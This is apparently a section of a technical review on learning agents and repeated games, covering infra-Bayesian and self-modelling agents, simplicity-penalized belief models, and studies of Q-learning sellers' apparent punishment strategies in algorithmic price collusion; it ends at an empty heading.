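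Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that could happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each strategy by its worst expected payoff over the set. The true distribution only has to lie inside one of these sets, which is much easier to arrange than including that exact distribution in the prior.

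A partial model might predict that the partner cooperates as long as the agent does, but not predict what follows a defection. In the running example, cooperating is then worth 10, while defecting is worth only 7 in the worst case, the same as against grim trigger. So the agent cooperates, even though it hasn't seen a punishment and doesn't believe one is likely.

The agent may also consider other models. Suppose it gives probability w to a model in which the partner always cooperates, and 1 − w to the partial model. Defecting is then worth 15w + 7(1 − w), so the agent cooperates if w is at most 3/8. A Bayesian who suspects grim trigger has the same threshold, because the agent's ignorance under the partial model lowers the value of defecting as much as the threat of punishment does for the Bayesian.

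This caution can protect cooperation or prevent it. If the agent knows that defecting guarantees 1 point a round but has no idea how its partner would respond to cooperation, it will keep defecting, because in the worst case cooperating earns 0. Partial models make it easier to include a true hypothesis, but they don't by themselves give the agent a reason to test what it doesn't know.

### Agents that model themselves

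The learners described so far predict their partners' moves and treat their own next move as a free choice. Meulemans and colleagues instead use "embedded" agents, which also predict their own moves as part of the same world. An embedded agent can therefore treat its own move as evidence about what a similar partner will do.

Their simplest example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between identical copies, with the same payoffs as the running example. Both copies cooperate, so defecting has probability zero, and the agent needs a way to work out what would happen if it defected. As in sequential equilibrium, they take the limit of small mistakes, but here the copies make the same mistakes at the same time. Both cooperate with probability 1 − ε, and both defect with probability ε. Given that the agent defects, its copy defects too, so defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 2. If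 the mistakes were independent, the copy would almost certainly still cooperate, and defecting would earn 3.

In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response when agents evaluate deviations by treating their own moves as evidence about what the others will do. The agents share one account of how their behaviour is related. In the subjective version, each agent has its own account, which must be correct on the equilibrium path. This version extends self-confirming equilibrium to agents that treat their own moves as evidence.

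Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such reasoning is rational. Defenders of causal decision theory object that the agent's choice doesn't affect its copy's, so defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does. Embedded agents follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected payoff when the action itself is treated as evidence about the world.

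The agents don't have to know from the start that they are copies. Suppose each cares only about the current round and gives probability α to the other being identical. Cooperating costs 1 point and brings 2 if the partner does the same, so it pays once the probability of a copy exceeds 1/2. Every round in which both make the same move raises that probability. After k rounds of mutual defection it is

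α / (α + (1 − α)m)

where m is the prior probability that an unrelated partner would have defected throughout those k rounds. With α = 0.2, the agents start cooperating when m falls below 1/4. If m never falls that far, they defect forever. The outcome therefore depends on the prior, and Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because a world with two identical agents is simpler to describe. They also prove that embedded agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, again assuming a grain of truth.

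The agents give no weight to the future, so threats play no part in their cooperation, although an observer could easily think they do. If a partner defects while the agent cooperates, the agent concludes that the partner isn't a copy and defects from then on. The partner loses as much as it would against grim trigger, but the agent defects only because its belief about who it is playing has changed.

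Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents built on large pretrained models consistently settled on cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. They attribute this to the agents inferring that their partners are similar. Cuhel, Za and Panos found related behaviour in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, which covers seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves, so cooperation depended on the correlation rather than the partner's identity.

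*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that models differ drastically in how they respond to information about a partner's similarity, and that they tend to rate themselves as highly similar to another model after reading its reasoning. When two copies of a model cooperate in an experiment, they may therefore be responding to similarity rather than to the prospect of retaliation. Pairing the model with partners it has no reason to consider similar to itself would help to separate these two explanations.

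## Can an agent learn to fear a punishment it almost never sees?

A learning agent experiences some punishment through exploration and accidents, but it may not retain what it learns if its predictive model of its partner favours simplicity. In *Machine-Learning to Trust*, Spiegler works out how much cooperation survives when every agent's beliefs come from such a model.

### A chain of players

The game is an endless chain of players who each move once. Cooperating reduces a player's payoff by θ, a number between 0 and 1. Each player gains 1 if the next player cooperates. Each player sees only the previous player's move. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if it raises the next player's probability of cooperating by at least θ.

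Let θ = 0.5, and suppose players cooperate with probability 0.9 after cooperation and 0.2 after defection. The difference, 0.7, exceeds θ, so every player strictly prefers to cooperate, even one whose predecessor has just defected. Nobody would therefore carry out the punishment. If the difference were below 0.5, everyone would defect. Cooperation can last only if the difference is exactly 0.5, which leaves players indifferent and so willing to respond to what they saw. The forgiving rule for private signals relied on the same indifference. With correct beliefs, even full cooperation is possible if players always cooperate after cooperation and cooperate half the time after defection.

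### What the predictor leaves out

Spiegler's players get their beliefs from a predictor that learns from the chain's past play. It sorts situations into categories and predicts the average behaviour in each category. It chooses the categories that minimise

c × (number of categories) + average squared prediction error

where c is a penalty on complexity. Machine-learning methods often include such a penalty to avoid fitting noise in the data.

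With a single cost level there are only two situations, "after cooperation" and "after defection". Merging them saves c and increases the average squared error by

f × (1 − f) × (difference in cooperation rates)²

where f is the share of rounds that follow cooperation. The product f(1 − f) is at most 1/4, when the two situations are equally common, and approaches zero as either becomes rare. Even a large error about a rare situation adds little to the average.

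For example, suppose players cooperate with probability 0.9 after cooperation and 0.4 after defection, so that in the long run they cooperate in 80% of rounds. A predictor with one category would predict 0.8 in both cases. It would be off by 0.1 in 80% of rounds and by 0.4 in the other 20%, so its average squared error would be 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.04. If c is also 0.04, the second category is only just worth keeping.

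If the players were slightly more cooperative, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45, they would cooperate in 90% of rounds. Merging would then add only 0.0225 to the error, so the predictor would merge. The merged model would predict most moves well, but it would leave out the punishment. Players would expect a 90% chance of cooperation whatever they did, so they would have no reason to give up 0.5 to cooperate.

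Since the difference must equal θ and f(1 − f) is at most 1/4, cooperation requires c ≤ θ²/4. At θ = 0.5, this limit is 0.0625. The table gives the most cooperative equilibrium for several penalties.

| Penalty c | Cooperation after cooperation | Cooperation after defection | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 80% |
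| 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

As the penalty rises, players have to defect more often to keep the punishment in the model. This lowers cooperation to 50%, after which it disappears.

Trust is harder to sustain when cooperating requires only a small sacrifice. At θ = 0.3, the limit on c is only 0.0225, so a penalty of 0.04 rules out cooperation that would be possible at θ = 0.5. A small sacrifice needs only a mild punishment to support it, and the predictor gains less by recording a mild punishment. This finding probably depends on the chain, where the punishment can't be harsher than necessary because players have to remain indifferent. Under grim trigger, a partner switches from always cooperating to always defecting, however small the temptation was.

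### When the stakes vary

Spiegler also lets the cost differ between chains. Players know their own chain's cost, but the predictor may group situations from chains with different costs. Grouping a rare threat with a common situation can keep the threat effective.

Suppose the cost is 0.9 or 0.6 with equal probability, and c = 0.16. If 0.9 were the only cost, players could cooperate at most 73% of the time. With both costs, Spiegler's formula allows just under 90% cooperation in the high-cost chains and none in the low-cost ones. The predictor groups defections in the high-cost chains with everything that happens in the low-cost chains, where nobody cooperates. Players in the high-cost chains therefore expect only about a 4% chance of cooperation after a defection, when the true figure is 47%. They cooperate only because they overestimate the punishment, which is really too weak to justify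 a cost of 0.9. Averaged over both kinds of chain, cooperation is still only about 45%.

The same kind of borrowing limits full cooperation. If players always cooperate at some cost level, there are no data on what follows a defection there. Spiegler assumes that the predictor puts this unobserved situation in the category whose average is closest to what players would actually do. The data in that category must come from another cost level where cooperation is incomplete, and each fully cooperative level needs a different one. Players can therefore cooperate fully at no more than half of the cost levels, however small c is.

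Cooperation also becomes rarer as the number of cost levels grows. To support some cooperation at m levels, the predictor generally needs at least m + 1 categories. With more categories, each covers less of the data on average and their predictions are closer together, so merging two adds less prediction error. Spiegler proves that cooperation at m levels is generally impossible if 2cm³ exceeds 1. With c = 0.001, at most seven levels can have any cooperation, whether there are ten levels or a thousand.

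### How often does punishment have to happen?

We can apply the same merging test to the running prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents each make an unintended move in 1% of rounds and respond to a defection with two rounds of mutual defection. They spend about 4% of their time punishing, and a predictor keeps punishment as a separate category if c is below about 0.035. If they make mistakes in only 0.1% of rounds, that limit falls to about 0.004. At c = 0.01, the threat of punishment would therefore survive only for the pair that makes more mistakes. Errors destroy cooperation under grim trigger, but here they sustain it by giving the predictor examples of punishment.

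An agent that forgets the threat may relearn it. Once it starts defecting, a partner that still retaliates will give it many new examples of punishment. Cooperation might then collapse and recover repeatedly. Spiegler's analysis doesn't cover this possibility because it is limited to equilibria.

How often players can cooperate depends heavily on c. In an appendix, Spiegler interprets c as the noise in a limited sample, since splitting the data leaves fewer observations for each estimate. A single move is a yes-or-no outcome with a variance of at most 0.25, so N rounds of data would justify a c of at most about 0.25/N. On this reading, c = 0.04 corresponds to only about six rounds. With 100 rounds, players facing θ = 0.5 could cooperate 99% of the time.

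With one cost level and a reasonable amount of data, the problem is small unless the designer sets a larger penalty than the noise justifies. It is more serious for agents that meet partners in many different circumstances. The noise has to fall roughly in proportion to 1/m³, where m is the number of cost levels, so ten times as many levels would require about a thousand times as much data.

Spiegler cautions that this interpretation is not a full foundation for the model. Players who relied on noisy samples would almost always strictly prefer one move to the other, whatever their predecessor had done, so nobody would punish. This is a problem in the chain game because cooperation there requires players to be exactly indifferent between the two moves. Two long-lived players don't need to be indifferent if they can punish each other's failures to punish.

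### Where the categories come from

Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium (2005) introduced the idea that players predict others by averaging over groups of situations. Each player sorts the points at which others move into "analogy classes", learns the average behaviour in each class, and plays a best response as if others behaved that way throughout the class. The averages must match actual play. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020) notes that later work usually took the classes as given and attributed them to coarse feedback or limited cognition. Spiegler instead derives them from the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity.

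This difference helps explain why coarse beliefs can also support cooperation. Jehiel and Samuelson's model assumes that players always make the most important distinction, between histories with a defection and those without one. In the small illustrative record, two thirds of the moves follow histories without a defection. By Spiegler's test, merging the two classes would add 2/9 × (5/8 − 1/4)², or about 0.031, to the squared error. A predictor with a penalty larger than that would merge them, and the players would lose their reason to cooperate.

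Coarse reasoning can also survive competition with more accurate reasoning. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) finds that players who use analogy classes can invade a population whose members model the game correctly, and that the two types can coexist.

### Threats that players must test

*Testing threats in repeated games* (Spiegler, 2005) takes the opposite approach and requires players to test a threat before they rely on it. In its model, each player must justify its behaviour to an outside observer. If a player gives up an immediate gain because it expects retaliation, it must already have taken that gain once in the same situation and shown what happened.

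Grim trigger can't sustain cooperation under this rule, because the first test ends cooperation permanently. Simple forgiving strategies also fail if they punish for a fixed number of rounds, whatever the other player does, and then return to where they were. Both players have to run their tests before cooperation settles, so the tests overlap, and one player ends up making a sacrifice during its punishment that no threat makes worthwhile.

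More responsive strategies can work. In one example, both players defect in the first round. In the second round, player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, and player 2 retaliates in the third. In the fourth round, player 2 defects while player 1 cooperates, and player 1 retaliates in the fifth. From then on they cooperate. Spiegler proves that five rounds is the shortest possible build-up to cooperation for patient players in games like the prisoner's dilemma.

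Players in *Testing threats in repeated games* know each other's strategies and test them only to persuade the observer. The paper also suggests treating the tests as a rule of thumb for players who are unsure whether the threats are real. A few deliberate tests at the start would give a learning agent evidence of punishment without continued defection. But if a predictor weights every round equally, those tests would make up a shrinking share of its evidence as cooperation continued.

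A similar opening can protect a threat when agents are penalized for the complexity of their own strategies. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) represents strategies as small machines and reduces a player's payoff each round for every internal state its machine has. Grim trigger needs one state for cooperating and one for punishing. Two grim-trigger players never use the punishing state against each other, so either player can raise its payoff by dropping that state, but its partner can then exploit that player.

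Suppose instead that both players defect for two rounds, then cooperate, and go back to the beginning if either departs from this pattern. They now also need the punishing states to get through the opening. If only long-run average payoffs count, this is a Nash equilibrium with the running payoffs as long as each state lowers a player's payoff by no more than 1/6 of a point per round. But once the opening is over, either player would gain by dropping those states. Muhammad and Joseph prove that if players can simplify their strategies during the game, permanent mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, however small that reduction is. An agent that keeps pruning its strategy as it learns seems closer to this second case.

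### Would better training data help?

One remedy is to give rare situations more weight. If the predictor in the single-cost chain counted "after defection" and "after cooperation" equally, merging them would add θ²/4 to its weighted error no matter how rare defection was. At θ = 0.5 and c = 0.04, players could then cooperate almost all the time instead of 80% of the time. Cooperation would still fail at c = 0.07, because equal weights already maximize the error that merging adds. Reweighting also can't help if the data contain no defections, and if there are only a few, it magnifies their noise.

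*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) finds the same limits in a different setting. A mediator, such as a route-planning app, learns to coordinate a group of agents from an expert's past recommendations. The paper constructs a game in which the mediator copies the expert perfectly in every situation the expert encountered, yet an agent's gain from ignoring the recommendations can grow in proportion to the length of the game. This happens because the expert's data never covered what to recommend after such a deviation.

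They offer two algorithms for this. One reweights the data and needs demonstrations that cover all the relevant situations. The other queries the expert for what it would recommend after deviations. Simulated deviations could fill the same gap for an agent learning about a partner, but only if the simulated partner responds as the real one would. If the simulator's author assumed retaliation, the agent will learn to expect it, whether or not the real partner would retaliate.

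Knowledge of the payoffs can make cooperation harder to sustain if it enters as a restriction on beliefs. Spiegler considers a predictor that must predict less cooperation when cooperating costs more. If one cost level is close to 1, sustaining cooperation there requires players to expect almost certain cooperation after cooperation. The restriction then forces them to expect at least as much at every lower cost, so all these situations are nearly alike and the predictor merges them. The right incentive at each cost would then require a separate category for defections at every level, but at one or more levels defections are too rare for that. Cooperation at every cost level is therefore impossible.

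An agent could also use the payoffs by keeping a distinction whenever ignoring it would lower its own payoff. This wouldn't help in Spiegler's chain, because an indifferent player earns the same by defecting as by cooperating and so loses nothing by forgetting the threat. But in the running prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8, an agent that defects when the punishment lasts two rounds gains 1 point and loses 1.44, so a learner that chose its categories by their effect on its own payoff would have a reason to remember the punishment.

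## What do reinforcement learners do when a partner deviates?

A Q-learner has no model of its partner, only estimates of its own long-run reward. The best-known evidence that such a learner can still punish a deviation comes from a simulated market that Calvano and colleagues described in 2020. They concluded that the sellers had learned a scheme of rewards and punishments, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, among others, now dispute that interpretation.

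### A forced price cut

In the main experiment, two sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same time in each round. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers met only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, while a price of about 1.92 would maximise their joint profit. Each seller chooses from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.92. It remembers both prices from the previous round, so its table covers 225 situations and has 3,375 entries.

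Both sellers start by choosing prices at random and explore less over time, with the exploration rate falling to 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. The discount factor is 0.95 and the learning rate α is 0.15. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and treated a session as finished once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

The sellers earned 85% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. They settled on a single constant price in only 28% of sessions. In the others, they settled on two different prices or moved through a short cycle. In about half of sessions, each seller was playing a best response to the other along the path they had reached, and sellers that were not playing a best response usually lost very little profit as a result. Off that path, the policies almost never formed a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

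Calvano and colleagues tested whether a price cut would have been profitable. Using the final policies, they forced one seller to cut its price for a single round to the level that earned the most against its rival's current price, then let both sellers follow their policies again. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then rose gradually, usually returning to their original level after five to seven rounds. Sellers that had settled on 1.78, for example, responded to a cut of any size by dropping to about 1.54. The forced cut lowered the deviator's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases.

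Calvano and colleagues had further reasons to call this punishment. After a small price cut, both sellers then charged even less than the deviator had, which would be odd if prices were merely drifting back to a resting point. Across different learning and exploration rates, sellers that responded more harshly also earned more (correlation 0.76). Prices came close to the one-round equilibrium when sellers had no memory or gave no weight to the future.

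Other results fit the punishment interpretation less well. The sellers responded in much the same way when both had deviated, although a simple penal code has no culprit to punish in that case. In 92% of sessions, they returned to their usual prices from all 225 situations. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained sellers with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The sellers then had to learn again, though this took less than a tenth of the original time.

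### What a deviation changes in the table

A partner's price cut affects a Q-learner in two ways. It puts the learner in a different situation, so the learner uses a different row of its table and may choose a different price at once. It also changes the learner's reward, which alters only the table entry for the price the learner has just charged. In the forced-cut test, the sellers were following their final policies, so the reply came entirely from the new row, which the seller had learned in training before the deviation.

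A Bayesian learner that sees one defection can immediately rule out that its partner cooperates unconditionally, which changes its predictions for every later situation. A Q-learner makes no such predictions, and what it learns about one price cut doesn't carry over even to a slightly larger one.

Each entry also changes slowly. With α = 0.15, an entry keeps 85% of its starting value after one visit, about 20% after ten, and about 4% after twenty. Calvano and colleagues set the exploration rate so that the sellers would visit each entry about 20 times through random moves alone.

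Most of those visits come early, when the partner is exploring too. The schedule implies that at the average visit, the partner was still picking three quarters of its prices at random. A learner can't learn much about punishment from such visits. Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that a rival that prices at random isn't punishing anything, so collusion can't be the best response to it.

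Later exploration teaches the sellers what follows a price cut, but little about whether the rival could reply better. Suppose the sellers settle on their prices after a million rounds. Each seller will still try each of the 15 prices at random about 300 times after that, which is plenty to learn what follows a cut. But to find out whether the rival would do better with a different reply, the sellers need two particular random moves in a row, the cut and then that reply. Any given pair will occur about 0.2 times on average in the rest of the session. The rival's entries for replies it doesn't normally choose therefore stay close to values from when its partner behaved differently. *Superstition and Rational Learning* found that rational experimenters also learn what follows one deviation but can stay wrong about what follows two.

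The starting values can replace exploration. In one variant, Calvano and colleagues set every entry to the same high number and turned off random moves. When a seller tried a price, the entry for that price fell at first, so the seller moved on to another. These sellers learned to collude almost perfectly.

### Q-learners and people in the prisoner's dilemma

A market with 15 prices allows too many strategies to list, so it is hard to describe what the sellers have learned. The prisoner's dilemma is much easier to analyse. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) trained Q-learners on 12 versions of it and compared them with people. Players got 25 points each if both defected, while a lone defector got 50 and its partner got 12. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48, and the discount factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.95.

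For each version, Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of learners with one round of memory and nearly the same settings as in the pricing experiment, then recorded 1,000 rounds with learning switched off. The people played for money and got a new partner after each game. After each round, the chance of another was δ. The researchers recruited 240 participants for the four versions with the highest values of R and δ, and used data from earlier experiments for the rest. The table gives the percentage of moves that were cooperative, with Q-learners first and people second.

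| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ = 0.5** | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| **δ = 0.75** | 0 / 19 | 0 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| **δ = 0.9** | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| **δ = 0.95** | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more in all 12 versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Both groups generally cooperated more when the reward was larger and when the future mattered more, as the theory suggests.

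In theory, with these payoffs, grim trigger deters defection only if δ is at least (50 − R)/25, which is 0.72, 0.4 and 0.08 for the three rewards. The threat of permanent defection could therefore sustain cooperation in every version except the one with R = 32 and δ = 0.5. Yet in four of the other eleven, the Q-learners cooperated at most 3% of the time.

More exploration raised cooperation in some games and lowered it in others. Kasberger and colleagues also trained learners with about 1,000 random visits per entry instead of 20. With δ = 0.95, cooperation rose from 55% to 85%, slightly above the human rate, when R was 40, but fell from 38% to 8% when R was 32.

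### How their strategies respond to a defection

The two groups used different strategies even where both cooperated often. The next table is for R = 48 and δ = 0.95. Its third column describes what happens if one of two players with the same strategy defects in a round where both should have cooperated. The human figures include variants with longer memory, such as tit-for-tat that retaliates only after two defections.

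| Strategy | Cooperates after | What follows one defection | Q-learners | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Mutual cooperation | Both defect forever | 0% | 49% |
| Tit-for-tat | The partner's cooperation | They take turns retaliating | 6% | 44% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both making the same move | Both defect once, then cooperate | 10% | 0% |
| Win-shift, lose-shift | Mutual defection | The same moves as without the defection | 64% | 0% |

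Two players using win-shift, lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If one of them defects when both should cooperate, both defect in the next round, as they would have anyway. The deviator earns 50 instead of 48 and loses nothing afterwards. An observer who saw only these two rounds could easily mistake the partner's defection for retaliation.

Kasberger and colleagues explain how learners can arrive at this strategy. While both are defecting, the entry for defecting may fall below the entry for cooperating in both tables at about the same time. Both then switch to cooperating, and the higher reward reinforces the switch. If they rarely experience what follows when only one of them defects, they may never learn that this earns the defector a higher reward. Keeping the exploration rate at 5% or more throughout training made the strategy less common but did not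 eliminate it.

Win-stay, lose-shift punishes deviations, and it became the most common strategy in the high-reward, high-δ games when the learners explored a lot. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a similar result for a pricing game. After a deviation, its Q-learner, trained against a copy of itself, charged the one-round equilibrium price for a single round and then returned to the collusive price.

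One round of punishment is sometimes too little, however. With R = 32, a defector gains 18 points and then loses only 7 in the round of mutual defection, so win-stay, lose-shift can't deter defection at any discount factor. Kasberger and colleagues call the strategy a subgame-perfect equilibrium at R = 32 and δ = 0.95, but it can't be one with these payoffs. The weak punishment may help explain why more exploration reduced cooperation in that game, where 92% of the learners ended up always defecting.

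Whether learners adopt grim trigger depends on how they are paired. Calvano and colleagues never observed it either, which they attributed to the random deviations that come with exploration. But when Kasberger and colleagues trained groups of ten learners that changed partners after each game, as the people had done, grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy and win-shift, lose-shift disappeared. Overall cooperation fell, staying below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48. Changing partners therefore doesn't explain the gap between learners and people.

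### Memory and timing

Remembering more rounds doesn't reliably increase cooperation. At δ = 0.95 and R = 40, with about 20 random visits per entry, cooperation fell from 55% with one round of memory to 45% with two and 41% with three. With about 1,000 visits per entry, cooperation was 85%, 97% and 91%. Longer memory makes more elaborate punishments possible, but it also gives the learner more situations to learn about.

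Learners with no memory have a table with only one row, so they can't respond to a defection by reading a different one. They can still keep prices high if they continue to explore at a low, constant rate. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) describes the mechanism for two sellers with a high and a low price. When both charge the low price for a while, the value of that price falls in both tables. Both sellers then switch to the high price at about the same time and profit from it, until one of them explores and finds that undercutting earns even more. Both return to the low price, and the cycle starts again.

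This cycle requires the sellers to change their prices at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues let each seller update its price at random times and varied how likely the two were to update together. When they never updated together, memoryless sellers made roughly competitive profits. The first seller to raise its price earned little from doing so because its rival was still charging the low price.

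For sellers with memory, the effect of update timing depended on what they could see. Sellers that saw the rival's current price kept prices high even when they never updated together, but those that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update had to update together most of the time to do so. To look for punishment, Conjeaud and colleagues forced price cuts and checked whether trained sellers' reactions formed a group distinct from those of untrained sellers. The reactions did so when the rival's current price was visible, but hardly at all when sellers saw only averages and rarely updated together. The check is suggestive, but it covers only ten training runs per setting, and a distinct reaction does not necessarily reduce the deviator's profit.

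### Choosing how much to explore

In these experiments, the researchers set the exploration rate. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) instead has two owners each choose a constant exploration rate for their own memoryless Q-learner. The two learners then play a game such as the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely.

A memoryless learner can respond to defection only by changing its estimates. Suppose a learner in the running prisoner's dilemma, with δ = 0.8 and α = 0.15, never explores and has estimates of 10 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If its partner defects once, the estimate for cooperating falls only to 9.7, and the learner keeps cooperating. That estimate drops below 5 only after 23 defections in a row. The learner then defects forever, because defecting always earns at least 1 point a round, which keeps the estimate for defecting at 5 or above.

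Conjeaud proves that every equilibrium in the owners' choice of exploration rates gives both of them more than mutual defection would (leaving aside equilibria in which owners randomise). The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose A's learner never explores and B's does. B's learner will eventually defect for long enough to make A's defect permanently. B's learner then mostly defects too, but it still cooperates by accident now and then. A therefore earns more than it would from mutual defection, and B earns less.
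2. If neither learner explores, the outcome depends on their starting values. Some pairs cooperate forever, and no pair averages less than it would from mutual defection, so both owners can expect to earn more than that.
3. An owner can therefore always beat the mutual-defection payoff by choosing not to explore. An equilibrium can't leave either owner with less than it could get this way.

In simulations of a pricing game, Conjeaud found a second equilibrium in which both owners set their learners to explore more than would maximise joint profit. A learner that explores more discovers sooner that undercutting is profitable, and it can exploit its partner until the partner's estimates adjust, so each owner has a reason to raise its learner's exploration rate. Raising the rate shortens the periods of cooperation, and if an owner raises it too far, those periods disappear.

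### Faster learners

Q-learning may be too slow for any of this to matter in a real market. If sellers set one price an hour, a million rounds would take more than a century. They could train their algorithms in simulation first, but the rematching result suggests that much of what the algorithms learned there wouldn't carry over to a new rival.

Frick tested a faster method called soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks to estimate the value of any price and to choose prices. Each update also changes the estimates for similar prices, so a seller doesn't have to learn each price's value separately. Sellers using this method could reach high prices within about 50,000 rounds, or roughly six years of hourly pricing.

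Their punishments were much less reliable. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in only 36% of Frick's tests, compared with more than 95% in the original experiment. In the remaining cases, the threat of punishment didn't make it worthwhile to keep prices high, although a deviator typically gained only a few hundredths of a percent.

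## Does the learned retaliation deter deviation?

In the original pricing experiment, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, which almost always lowered that seller's profit. But a seller exploiting its rival could deviate for more than one round, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso worked out the most profitable deviation of any length. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the same simulated market, then switched off learning and tested the resulting policies.

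### One price cut or a whole plan

The forced price cut had much the same effect as in 2020. The rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, and prices usually returned to their earlier pattern, after about five rounds on average. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average the deviator gained 0.035 in the round of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards, compared with a profit of about 0.32 per round.

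A frozen rival's next price depends only on the two prices in the last round, so a computer can calculate a seller's best price exactly in each of the 225 situations. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for all 2,048 sellers, the best plan earned 17.5% more on average than the seller's own policy. That gain is more than half of what the high prices had added to a typical seller's profit. Only 124 sellers were playing a best response, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

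An example in the running prisoner's dilemma, at δ = 0.8, has both features. Suppose A always cooperates. B also cooperates, except that it defects for one round whenever A has just defected while B cooperated. If an experimenter forces A to defect once, A goes back to cooperating just as B retaliates. A earns 3, then 0, then 2 in every later round, for a discounted total of 9.4 instead of the 10 from cooperating throughout, so A loses by deviating. But if A defects in every round, B alternates between cooperating and defecting, and A earns 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on, for a discounted total of about 10.6.

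Under the one-shot deviation principle, checking single deviations is enough only if they are checked after every history. In this example, the profitable deviation is for A to defect again after its first defection. The forced-cut test covers only the first defection.

Calvano and colleagues had reported that both sellers were playing best responses along their usual path in about half of sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the 2020 procedure as searching for better prices on that path while assuming that the seller would otherwise keep to its own policy. They also trained their main population differently, for a fixed two million rounds with a restart from random prices every 10,000 rounds. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that better training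 reduces this gain without eliminating it.

In calculating these gains, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also assume that the rival has stopped learning, arguing that firms would train their algorithms before using them. A rival that kept learning would revise its table as it lost money round after round, and the plan might stop working. The deviator would also need to know the rival's whole policy in advance, so a real competitor would probably gain less than 17.5%.

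### What else could explain the price war?

In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) had already cast doubt on the price war as evidence. They reduced the market to two prices, which turns it into a prisoner's dilemma with 16 strategies for each seller, and constructed a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium. After the first seller cuts its price, its own policy keeps the price low for one more round, and the second seller cuts too. Both then return to the high price. The first seller loses from this at any discount factor above about 0.27.

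The second seller does retaliate in this example. But the first seller's policy keeps its price high when the second undercuts it, so the second could undercut in every round without being punished. An experimenter who forced only the first seller to cut its price would miss this.

In 1,000 simulations with two prices, about 43% of pairs ended in an equilibrium with some form of punishment, 4% always charged the low price, and 53% were not in equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so much of the high pricing did not depend on a punishment equilibrium.

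When sellers have more prices to choose from, researchers can also force one to raise its price. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises set off price wars too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw this in 960 of their 1,024 pairs. When one seller raised its price to the level that would maximise joint profit, its rival cut its own price from about 1.78 to about 1.51.

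This test can't rule out a punishment scheme. Although it would be strange for a human cartel to punish a member for charging too much, Abreu's penal codes respond to any departure from the agreed path. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, make a similar point about grim trigger, but find it puzzling that algorithms would learn such behaviour by trial and error. Epivent and Lambin also found that sellers could settle on outcomes worse than the one-round equilibrium and punish departures from them.

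The return to high prices is even weaker evidence. When both policies are frozen, each of the 225 situations leads to exactly one next situation, so prices must eventually repeat. In 89% of the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained, every starting situation led to the same prices. Such a pair will return to its usual prices after any disturbance.

Pairs of sellers whose tables contained random numbers returned to their earlier prices after a deviation 70% of the time and took about 14 rounds, while trained pairs returned 99% of the time and took about five. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, but much of the pattern appears without any learning.

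An effective punishment scheme can also bring players back to cooperation from every situation. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift return to mutual cooperation from all four situations in the prisoner's dilemma, and that strategy deters defection in den Boer and colleagues' market. Returning to cooperation from every situation is therefore not evidence for or against punishment.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also checked whether the sellers' tables were too small to hold a punishment strategy. They wrote two strategies by hand in a table of the same size. One charged the low price for as long as its rival undercut it and then forgave. The other never forgave, and kept punishing whenever its own price in the previous round was low. Both worked as intended, so the size of the table did not keep the sellers from learning such a strategy.

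### Meeting a new partner

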